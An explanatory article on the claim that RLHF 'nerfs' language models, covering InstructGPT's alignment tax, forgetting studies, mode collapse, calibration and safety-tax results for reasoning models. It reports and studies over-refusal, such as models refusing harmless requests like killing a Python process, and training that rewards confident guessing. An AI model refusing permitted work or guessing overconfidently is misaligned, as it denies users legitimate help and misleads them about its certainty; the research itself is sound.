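# The claim that RLHF "lobotomizes" or nerfs language models

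## How RLHF works and what it first cost, up to 2022

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to give answers that people prefer. Many users think it also damages the model. They say that the company "lobotomized" or "nerfed" a model that used to be cleverer, usually for the sake of safety. The worry is older than ChatGPT. In an April 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues wrote that people often asked whether training a model to behave as intended "will compromise AI capabilities".

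The complaint runs together four claims, any of which could be true without the others:

1. The model loses ability. It gets things wrong that it used to get right.
2. The model becomes overconfident, and its answers become more alike.
3. The model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.
4. The chatbot gets worse in the months after its launch.

Training changes a model's weights, the stored numbers that make up the model. Users talk to a product that combines those weights with hidden instructions, filters that block some requests, and often a setting for how long the model may think before it answers. A company can change these other parts overnight without training anything, so if a chatbot gives a worse answer than it did the day before, that is weak evidence that RLHF made the model worse.

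### Training InstructGPT

A language model begins as a base model, which is trained only to predict the next piece of text. Base models contain a great deal of knowledge but are awkward to use. When researchers asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, for a short story in French about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more requests for stories, which would be a reasonable continuation of a web page full of writing prompts.

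In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps.

In the first stage, the contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some they had written themselves. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

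Next the contractors ranked answers. For each of some 33,000 prompts the training set held between four and nine answers by the model, in order from best to worst. From these rankings the researchers trained a second, smaller model, the reward model, to put a number on how much people would like an answer. For each pair of answers, training pushes down the quantity

−log σ(r(better) − r(worse)),

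where r is the score and σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. A lead of one point means a 73% chance that a person would pick that answer.

The last step is the reinforcement learning itself, on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this process tends to find odd answers that score well and that nobody would like. So the researchers subtracted a cost, the KL penalty, which grows as the model drifts from its starting point:

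reward = r(x, y) − β · log(π_new(y|x) / π_start(y|x)).

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and the two π terms are the probabilities that the current model and the imitation-trained model give to that answer. The number β sets how strong the penalty is.

This procedure trains the model towards whatever the contractors prefer and is not specific to safety. Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors to put helpfulness first during training, and the finished model would give tips on shoplifting when asked. RLHF can also be used to teach a model to refuse, but the researchers left that for later.

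The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 ± 3% of comparisons. They still preferred it 71 ± 4% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of good behaviour, a technique known as few-shot prompting. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, had similar preferences. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, such as summaries, the rate of invented content fell from 41% for GPT-3 to 21% for InstructGPT. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

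### What the first models lost

People can prefer an answer because it is on topic and nicely laid out, so these figures don't show that the model kept its abilities. For that, Ouyang and colleagues ran academic tests, and here the critics have a point. SQuAD asks questions about a passage. DROP does too, but its questions need counting or arithmetic. HellaSwag asks for the sensible continuation of a paragraph, and the last test is translation from French to English. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models with no worked examples in the prompt:

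| Test | GPT-3 | After imitation | After RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, version 2 (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

F1 and BLEU measure how much the model's words overlap with a reference answer or translation. Plain RLHF lowered the model's F1 score on SQuAD by about a third and its BLEU score on translation by more than a third.

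These declines don't all have the same cause. Most of the decline on DROP came from the imitation stage, before any reinforcement learning. It also looks partly like a change in answering style, since with a few worked examples in the prompt, the imitation-trained model scored 35.9 against GPT-3's 35.3. Some of the decline may be due to overlap scoring, which gives a lower score to a full-sentence reply when the reference answer is two words. On SQuAD and translation, reinforcement learning caused most of the decline, and worked examples did not reverse it.

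To reduce these losses, the researchers tried a variant called PPO-ptx, which mixed the reward-driven updates with ordinary next-word prediction on the kind of text GPT-3 had learned from. This recovered much of the lost performance and hardly changed the contractors' preferences. The HellaSwag score rose above GPT-3's. With worked examples in the prompt, the SQuAD score was about equal to GPT-3's (69.9 against 69.8), while DROP stayed about two points lower and translation about three. Ouyang and colleagues usually mean this version when they write "InstructGPT".

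A stronger KL penalty did not work nearly as well. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the researchers raised the penalty's coefficient, β, to a hundred times its default, but the reading scores still did not fully recover and the reward dropped sharply. This is probably because the penalty keeps the model close to its starting point only on the training prompts, which were over 96% English.

How much the losses mattered depended on what the customer wanted. About 57% of customers' use of OpenAI's models was open-ended writing and brainstorming, and about 18% was question answering and classification. A customer who wanted marketing copy gained a lot, but one who translated French would have been better off staying with GPT-3.

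InstructGPT also hedged too much, a habit that later users would recognise. In one example, chosen by the researchers to illustrate this, they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately because there were too many factors. GPT-3 had answered the same question by saying that a pumpkin is a strong magnet. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged because their instructions had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. This is a real and annoying fault, but it is hardly a loss of intelligence.

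### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues called the lost test scores an "alignment tax". Later papers also cite *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Askell, Bai and colleagues, for the term. Askell's group had found that mild interventions did not compromise the performance of large models. The researchers who used the term worried that if the well-behaved model were also the weaker one, companies would have a reason to release the less well-behaved model instead.

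Jan Leike, one of the two team leads on InstructGPT, later divided the alignment tax into three kinds in a post called *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is ability that the unaligned model had and the aligned one lacks. A development tax is the money and labour that alignment takes. For InstructGPT, his rough guess was 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay, which was about nine months for GPT-3 and closer to three once OpenAI had the tools in place. Only the performance tax bears on the lobotomy claim. Leike proposed measuring it in computing power. If the aligned model always has to write two answers and keep the better one to match the unaligned model's score, the tax is 100%. The tax is negative when alignment training raises a score.

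Leike also counted content restrictions as a performance tax. His example was DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator whose cautious safety measures at launch made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Such restrictions can make a model less useful even if its weights have lost no capability.

RLHF's effect on ability seemed to depend on model size. Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, training them to be both helpful and harmless. The small models then scored lower on standard tests, a tax the researchers called "severe". The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than their base versions when the prompt contained no worked examples, and equally well when it did. RLHF also made large models that had already been trained on code better at programming. The researchers gave "an almost-categorical no" to the question of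 whether alignment training compromises the abilities of large models.

That claim is a bit strong for the evidence. The researchers themselves described the gains as modest, and on the programming test a base code model with a good prompt did slightly better than the RLHF model. The human feedback came almost entirely from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the small models were learning from data that didn't suit them, which may have exaggerated their losses. More importantly, Bai and colleagues' main set of tests left out translation, SQuAD and DROP, where InstructGPT had lost most. Both papers used HellaSwag, on which the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT had lost nearly four points with plain RLHF. So size probably helps, but a large model can still lose skills that the tests don't cover.

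Bai and colleagues also found two of the other problems that people complain about. Reinforcement learning made outputs much narrower, and some early versions gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers attributed this to flat refusals being easy to learn and scoring well for harmlessness, while being helpful is hard. They partly fixed it by training on a larger share of ordinary requests.

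### Forgetting since 2022

InstructGPT's decline in French is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks as it trains on new ones. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) observed this in OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model that had already been through imitation training. They had the model write several answers to each prompt, kept the one that the reward model scored highest, trained the model on those answers, and repeated the process. As the reward rose, the model kept getting worse at translation and reading comprehension. It improved at common-sense question answering at first, then got worse at that too.

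The best method they found was a surprisingly crude one, averaging each weight's values from before and after RLHF. At a given level of reward, this preserved more of the model's earlier skills than nearly all the alternatives they tried, though some loss remained.

Newer studies test whether reinforcement learning damages a model's existing skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, by either imitation or reinforcement learning, with dozens of settings for each. Among models that had become equally good at the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept their old skills almost intact, while those trained by imitation lost some of theirs, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

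Models forgot more the further their answer probabilities on the new task moved from where they began. This distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image classifier and 71% in the language models. Reinforcement learning tends to keep the distance small because the model trains on its own answers, so training mostly changes the probabilities of answers it was already likely to give. Imitation moves the model towards someone else's answers, which may be far from its own. In the toy classifier, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out the set of correct answers closest to the original model, and imitating those answers caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

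*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most runs. Training on the model's own fresh answers mattered much more, and even training by imitation caused much less forgetting when the model generated new answers to imitate at the start of each pass through the data.

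Chen and colleagues simulated forgetting with simple curves and found that whether reinforcement learning or imitation forgot more depended on the shape of the model. In theory, reinforcement learning might be expected to forget more, because it concentrates a model's probability on a peak, while imitation spreads it over everything in the target. This happened when the model was a single hump that had to move to a new place: reinforcement learning lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old knowledge, against 0.64 for imitation. When the model had two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, reinforcement learning moved the second and left the first largely alone, while imitation reduced the overlap with the old one by 0.12. Chen and colleagues think real language models are more like the second case.

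Work from 2026 is consistent with this. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), models that learned a coding task from their own outputs kept their scores on unrelated tests better than a model that imitated a fixed set of successful solutions. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) suggests that even correct examples can do harm because the model fits their style along with their content, and fitting the style can shift its earlier judgements. Its proof covers only a very simple model that outputs one token.

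I don't think these experiments show that RLHF is harmless. The main comparisons used small models and scored answers as right or wrong, whereas RLHF rewards answers for being likeable. Older results also suggest that RLHF can do harm. InstructGPT practised on its own answers, with a KL penalty, and still lost 14 points on SQuAD beyond what it had lost from imitation. Lin and colleagues' model also learned from its own answers. One possible reason is that a right-or-wrong reward stops changing the model once its answers are right, while a reward model can nearly always give a slightly higher score, so training continues to change the model. That is a guess, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know how their rule behaves in the largest models.

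The broadest survey is less favorable to reinforcement learning and also less alarming overall. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 models with their earlier versions, question by question. An average score can hide forgetting, because a model that forgets one president's name and learns another's scores the same. Training base models into assistants or reasoning models caused low to moderate forgetting, worst on questions about culture and general knowledge. It also brought gains in mathematics, often large ones. Imitation and reinforcement learning had such similar effects on reasoning tasks that the researchers didn't separate them. Merging models, a technique related to Lin and colleagues' averaging, did not reliably help.

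Harmon and colleagues also warn that a model that now gets a question wrong has not necessarily lost the knowledge. Some models specialised for code answered a question about who was president of the United States and then went on to write code, often with the answer buried inside it. Including a few examples in the prompt reduced the problem.

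## Confidence and variety in answers: GPT-4's report in 2023 and the studies since

A model can retain all its knowledge and still become worse to talk to if it becomes overconfident or gives the same answer every time. Much of the suspicion that RLHF does this goes back to *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture. Mode collapse means that a model puts nearly all its probability on a few outputs when many others would make sense.

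janus compared davinci, a base model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with text-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When janus asked text-davinci-002 whether bugs are real, it replied over and over that there is no one answer to this question, often with a probability above 99% on each next word. When janus asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. text-davinci-002 usually favoured 97, 33 or 42, and gave its top choice a probability of anywhere from 10% to 70%, depending on the wording. An even spread would give each number about 1%.

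Changing the prompt worked better than the obvious fix of raising the temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities before the model picks each word. A temperature of 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text was nonsense. But when janus had text-davinci-002 imitate a Python interpreter, its random numbers were more evenly spread than davinci's.

In the post's original title, janus attributed all this to RLHF. janus then learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. OpenAI had trained it to imitate answers that people had rated highly. janus had discussed the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people for months, and nobody had pointed out the mistake.

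A later post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, repeated some of the tests on text-davinci-003, which did have RLHF, and found that it did not collapse onto 97. In another of janus's examples, text-davinci-002 kept ending a story with the narrator walking out, but davinci also ended it that way, at least at a low temperature.

One commenter was not convinced, having spent hours trying to get Japanese-style verse out of text-davinci-003 and got only greeting-card sentiment, a problem that didn't occur with text-davinci-002. The commenter also objected to the post's measure, the spread of next-word probabilities. A model's wording could vary widely even if every story ended at a wedding party. The post's author had tried comparing the meanings of whole answers, but gave up because the method rated similar answers as far apart.

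### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) offers something rarer, a comparison of a leading model with its own base version. OpenAI gave both of them the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15, sometimes by a lot:

| Exam | Questions | Base model (%) | After RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
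| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3 | 71.7 |
| AMC 12 (school mathematics contest) | 25 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| GRE, quantitative part | 40 | 57.5 | 67.5 |
| Advanced Sommelier, theory | 385 | 74.8 | 77.1 |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment | 1,080 | 77.9 | 74.7 |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7 | 57.8 |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0 | 76.7 |
| Average of all 28 exams | | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Most of the large score changes are on short exams. The drop in microeconomics, for example, is four questions. The RLHF model got about 35 more questions wrong on the medical exam, which is long enough to take more seriously. But it did slightly better on all three wine exams, which are also fairly long, so it's hard to see a pattern.

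If RLHF had lobotomized GPT-4, these exams should show it, and they don't, but they are a limited test. Both models' prompts included worked examples, which is a fair way to compare knowledge but not how most people use a chatbot. OpenAI left written answers out of the comparison because its method for collecting them probably favoured the model that follows instructions. The exams also didn't test translation, one of the skills InstructGPT had lost.

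RLHF improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a test that pairs true answers with false ones that sound right, such as the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and most of GPT-4's lead appeared after RLHF. OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions, so the size of the gain is a little uncertain.

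Calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right, got worse. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|.

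Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 of them are right. The gap is 0.20, and if the model gives no other answers, the ECE is also 0.20. If it also gives 100 answers at 60% confidence and 60 of them are right, the ECE falls to 0.10.

OpenAI measured GPT-4's confidence as the probability it gave to each of the letters A to D on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The calibration plots in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* show an expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, of 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training. Post-training therefore made calibration worse, widening the gap about tenfold to 7.4 percentage points, though the model's confidence was still a fair guide to whether its answers were correct.

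Chatbot users don't normally see these probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) tested asking models how confident they were. For both ChatGPT and GPT-4, the stated confidence was much better calibrated than the underlying probabilities. For GPT-4, it remained better even after the researchers rescaled the probabilities to correct for overconfidence. Apparently RLHF had distorted the probabilities without removing the models' ability to tell which answers were uncertain.

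The same paper warns that ECE can miss an important flaw. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for finding the wrong answers.

### Why rewards make a model overconfident

Base models tend to be well calibrated because next-word training penalizes miscalibration. The training loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that came next. A model that gives 90% to things that happen 70% of the time can lower its loss by becoming less sure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument precise for one simple kind of calibration. If a model is miscalibrated by that measure, scaling some of its probabilities up or down would reduce the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum.

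RLHF has a different goal. It maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty, the cost for drifting from the starting model. For a given prompt x, that goal equals a constant minus β times the KL distance between the current model and the following one:

π*(y|x) = π_start(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The best score therefore comes from matching π* exactly. The ideal RLHF model's probability for each answer is the original probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one.

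If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the favoured answer's probability rises to 88% at β = 0.5 and to 99.995% at β = 0.1. Under the reward model described earlier, a one-point lead means that people would pick the favoured answer 73% of the time. So RLHF can make a model almost always give an answer that about a quarter of people wouldn't pick. Even a lead of 0.1, which means that people would pick the favoured answer only 52 or 53% of the time, raises its probability from 50% to 73% at β = 0.1.

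The same arithmetic can ruin calibration without lowering accuracy. Suppose a model answers a set of two-choice questions, giving its favoured answer a probability of 70% each time, and that answer is correct 70% of the time. Suppose also that the model cannot distinguish the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the favoured answer earns 0.7 on average and the other 0.3. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy gives the favoured answer a probability of 99.2%. That answer is still correct only 70% of the time, so the calibration error rises from zero to 0.29.

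This increases the reward. A model that picks answers in proportion to its 70/30 probabilities gets 58% of these questions right, because it sometimes picks the less likely answer. The overconfident model gets nearly 70% right.

The formula gives no reason to think that training of this kind must prune rare knowledge, as critics sometimes suppose. With finite rewards and β above zero, exp(r/β) is always positive, so any answer that was possible before training stays possible. Two answers with equal rewards also keep the same odds relative to each other, however rare they both are. But an answer can become so rare that nobody ever sees it, which for a user may be as bad as losing it. A different prompt changes both the starting probabilities and the rewards, so it can sometimes bring the answer back.

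Actual training falls short of this ideal. The updates that raise one answer's score also change weights that the model uses for other tasks, which is probably why InstructGPT became somewhat worse at French.

The formula also suggests why text-davinci-002 could collapse to a narrow range of answers without any RLHF. Training a model to imitate only the answers that people rate highly shifts probability towards popular answers, as RLHF does.

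### Studies of variety

The best-known direct test is *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues. They compared imitation training with RLHF on summarising text and following instructions. The RLHF models did better on inputs unlike those in training, but their answers to the same repeated input varied much less than those of the imitation-trained models. That combination suits someone who wants one good summary better than someone who wants twenty ideas for a novel.

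West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had models pick random numbers, play games such as rock-paper-scissors, and write poems, all tasks on which being predictable is a handicap. Base models generally did better than the versions trained to be assistants, which favoured certain numbers, became easy to predict in some game positions, and wrote pleasant but less original poems. This supports the lobotomy claim, because the base model has a useful ability that the assistant version partly lacks. The web essay *Generative AI mode collapse* calls the loss of creativity "severe" and describes models that refuse to write poetry without rhymes.

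Some of the loss of variety may come from the people who rate the answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of it to their preference for text that feels familiar. A reward model trained on their choices picks up the same preference, and the exponential in the formula magnifies it. The paper also describes a simple remedy, in which the user asks for five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, instead of one. This restores a good deal of variety without changing the weights, so the model must have retained at least some of it.

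*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) raised the broader worry that language models give such similar answers to open-ended requests that they could harm human creativity in the long run. In its main example, the answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" supposedly fell into just two clusters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined this example and found that the two clusters weren't there. They plotted the answers, ran clustering methods on them, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. All three analyses contradicted the original description. They also objected that *Artificial Hivemind* had used answers to unrelated prompts as the baseline for judging how similar answers to the same prompt were. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. This choice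 of baseline accounted for much of the reported sameness, but not all of it.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting reliably increased variety, whereas *Artificial Hivemind* had concluded that the solution must come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues left open whether the hivemind is real. Even if it is, *Artificial Hivemind* mostly compared finished assistants with each other, so its results can't separate the effect of RLHF from the effect of learning from similar web text.

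### Calibration and guessing since GPT-4

Newer work on calibration mostly agrees with OpenAI's plots. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was clearly overconfident after direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Further fine-tuning improved the model's calibration, but models pushed hard for accuracy could reach a point where they could no longer be well calibrated without some trade-off.

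*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning and DPO make models overconfident because their training objectives reward overconfidence, while imitation training rewards well-calibrated probabilities. Imitation training cut the calibration error of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 0.163 to 0.034. The paper proposes adding a round of imitation training after reinforcement learning, using the model's own answers as examples.

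*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also attributes poor calibration to the chat format. Assistants are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own earlier output than when a user supplies it. But the paper's general statement that RLHF harms calibration relies on the GPT-4 result, so it isn't separate confirmation of it.

Poor calibration is easy to confuse with making things up, which base models also do. Kalai and colleagues show that a well-calibrated base model has to make some errors. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but its output would then no longer match its training text. Companies can teach a model to do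 this in post-training, and there is evidence that RLHF reduces some kinds of false statement, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Kalai and colleagues argue that finished models still guess rather than answer "I don't know" because of how tests are scored. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. A company that trains for high scores will therefore get a model that guesses.

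They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, the penalty is nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering, while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point. Several exams for people, including older versions of the American SAT, have also taken off points for wrong answers.

How often a model guesses doesn't measure its calibration. A model that answered every question and marked each doubtful answer as 20% likely to be correct could be perfectly calibrated. Comparing how often two companies' models guess also wouldn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the models differ in their base training, the rest of their post-training and much else.

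## Refusals and reasoning: what safety training costs, 2023 to 2026

The best-known story about safety training making a model dumber begins with a drawing of a unicorn. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at Microsoft, had access to GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it, and he asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams from code. He said in Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023) that he chose a unicorn because his three-year-old daughter loved them, and that he was fairly sure nobody had put a TikZ unicorn online for the model to copy. The drawing was abstract and imperfect, but it had the right parts, and Bubeck took it as a sign that GPT-4 understood what a unicorn is. Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues described their tests of this early version in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*.

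The part about safety comes from a talk by Bubeck that people passed around in 2023. A commenter summarised it in *Is it just me or GPT-4's quality has significantly deteriorated lately?*, a Hacker News thread started by the user behnamoh. According to the commenter, Bubeck repeated his request for a unicorn each time OpenAI supplied a new version, and the unicorns got better until OpenAI began to concentrate on safety, then got worse. Another commenter concluded that if the unicorn had deteriorated this much, everything else about the model must have too. A third theorised that a language model connects everything it learns to everything else, so forcing it to accept things that conflict with the rest should weaken its thinking in general.

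If the summary is right, GPT-4 got worse at something that has nothing to do with safety. That is quite believable, since InstructGPT got worse at French, which has nothing to do with safety either. But a model in development changes in many ways from one version to the next, and the drawings can't show which change made them worse. A model also draws a different unicorn each time, so a fair test would need many drawings from each version, judged by people who didn't know which version had made them. Even that would test only drawing in TikZ. On exams, the GPT-4 that OpenAI released did as well as its base model. The computer scientist Kathleen McKeown said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that OpenAI's work on safety might have affected GPT-4's other abilities, but nobody outside the company could check.

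### Unable or unwilling

Most complaints about safety training concern models that can do a task but refuse to, rather than the lost ability that a worsening drawing suggests. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, a 2026 model, describes an extreme case. Without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for the public, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The released version refuses to write even a demonstration attack, so a security researcher who tried it might wrongly conclude that it was bad at security.

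Safety training deliberately teaches models to refuse to write attacks, but it can also lead them to refuse harmless requests by mistake, which is known as over-refusal. For example, someone who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a frozen program, but a model that has learned to treat the word "kill" as a sign of harm may reply that it can't help with violence.

XSTest, published by Röttger and colleagues in 2023, measures this with 250 harmless prompts of that kind and 200 harmful ones for contrast. Meta's Llama 2 flatly refused more than a third of the harmless prompts with Meta's original system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before a conversation. Without those instructions, it refused less than half as often with the same weights, so even over-refusal is only partly due to training.

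The amount of safety training also matters. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi and colleagues added safety examples to the data that taught LLaMA models to follow instructions. When these made up about 3% of the data, a few hundred examples, the models became much safer and lost little on standard benchmarks. With too many, the models started to refuse safe prompts that looked like unsafe ones. This makes the argument hard to settle with benchmarks, because a model can become more irritating to use while its scores stay about the same.

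In August 2025, OpenAI changed how it trains models to handle potentially unsafe requests. Its older method trained a model to either answer in full or refuse, depending on whether the request seemed acceptable. That works badly for dual-use questions, whose answers have both innocent and dangerous uses. A person who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix is probably trying to stay safe, but the model can't verify that. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method that evaluates the answer instead of the person's intentions. Reinforcement learning lowers the reward for unsafe answers in proportion to the harm they could do and raises it for helpful ones, even those that help only indirectly. The model can then be rewarded for explaining which products to keep apart and why, without giving a recipe.

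OpenAI compared GPT-5, which had this training, with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. GPT-5 was safer on dual-use prompts, its remaining failures were less severe, and it was substantially more helpful. That comparison alone wouldn't prove much, because the two models differ in many other ways. But OpenAI also ran controlled experiments and reported that human and automated judges consistently preferred the new method. If those results are right, some of the unhelpfulness that users blamed on safety came from a crude method of safety training.

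### The safety tax on reasoning models

The strongest evidence that safety training can make a model dumber comes from reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took three open 32-billion-parameter reasoning models built from the same Qwen chat model: s1.1-32B, LIMO-32B and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. To teach each model to refuse harmful requests, they trained it to imitate one of two sets of 1,000 examples.

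The researchers built the first dataset, DirectRefusal, themselves. Each example has a harmful question, a short, fixed piece of reasoning, and a flat refusal. The second is a sample from SafeChain, an existing dataset in which the model reasons at length about the harmful question before it answers. The researchers trained the model on the examples five times over, updating all its weights.

To measure safety they asked 1,000 new harmful questions and had another model count the harmful answers. To measure reasoning they used AIME 2024, a school mathematics contest with 30 questions; GPQA, a set of science questions at doctoral level; and MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. These are the results for s1.1-32B:

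| Version | AIME (%) | GPQA (%) | MATH500 (%) | Average (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Of the results in this literature, the one for DirectRefusal comes closest to justifying the word "lobotomized". Ten minutes of training on eight graphics processors almost eliminated harmful answers but cut the model's average reasoning score by 31 points. It then scored eight points lower than it had as a chat model, before it was trained to reason.

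Training on SafeChain lowered the model's reasoning score by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the questions. The drop on AIME was three questions, which could be chance, but the model also scored lower on the other two tests. These results contradicted the SafeChain paper, which had reported that training on its data could make a model safer and also improve its reasoning on some benchmarks.

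The other two models followed roughly the same pattern on GPQA, the one reasoning test that Huang and colleagues report for all three. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by only one point but also did little for its safety, reducing harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. With LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by eight points, and the rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. That result doesn't fit the trade-off between safety and reasoning that Huang and colleagues describe, because reasoning declined without any gain in safety.

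The size of the tax depends on the baseline. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning score from the model just before safety training, which is the natural baseline for measuring that training's effect. But reasoning training had already undone much of the chat model's safety, raising the rate of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. The SafeChain version of s1.1-32B still scored almost 16 points higher on reasoning than the chat model, though it was less safe.

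It isn't clear why refusals should hurt mathematics. One possibility is that every DirectRefusal example had the same brief thinking, so a model might learn to think briefly about everything, including contest problems. Some of the lost score would then reflect a change in behaviour that longer thinking could reverse. But brevity can't be the whole explanation, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance of safety and ability.

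Huang and colleagues suggest another explanation for the DeepSeek model's small loss. The SafeChain examples came from a larger DeepSeek model, so they probably resembled what the smaller one would have written. That fits what Shenfeld's and Chen's groups found, that models forget less when they train on text close to their own.

One of their examples, a request for the Spanish equivalent of the English F-word, looks like a real loss of ability. Before safety training, s1.1-32B reasoned for several hundred words and found the right answer. After training on SafeChain, it still tried to answer but gave other rude words instead. The example also shows how broad "harmful" can be in these datasets, since any large Spanish dictionary would answer the question.

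None of these tests would detect over-refusal. The safety questions are all meant to be harmful and the reasoning questions are obviously harmless, so a model could refuse a request that only sounds harmful, such as killing a Python process, without losing points on either.

### Teaching refusal with less damage

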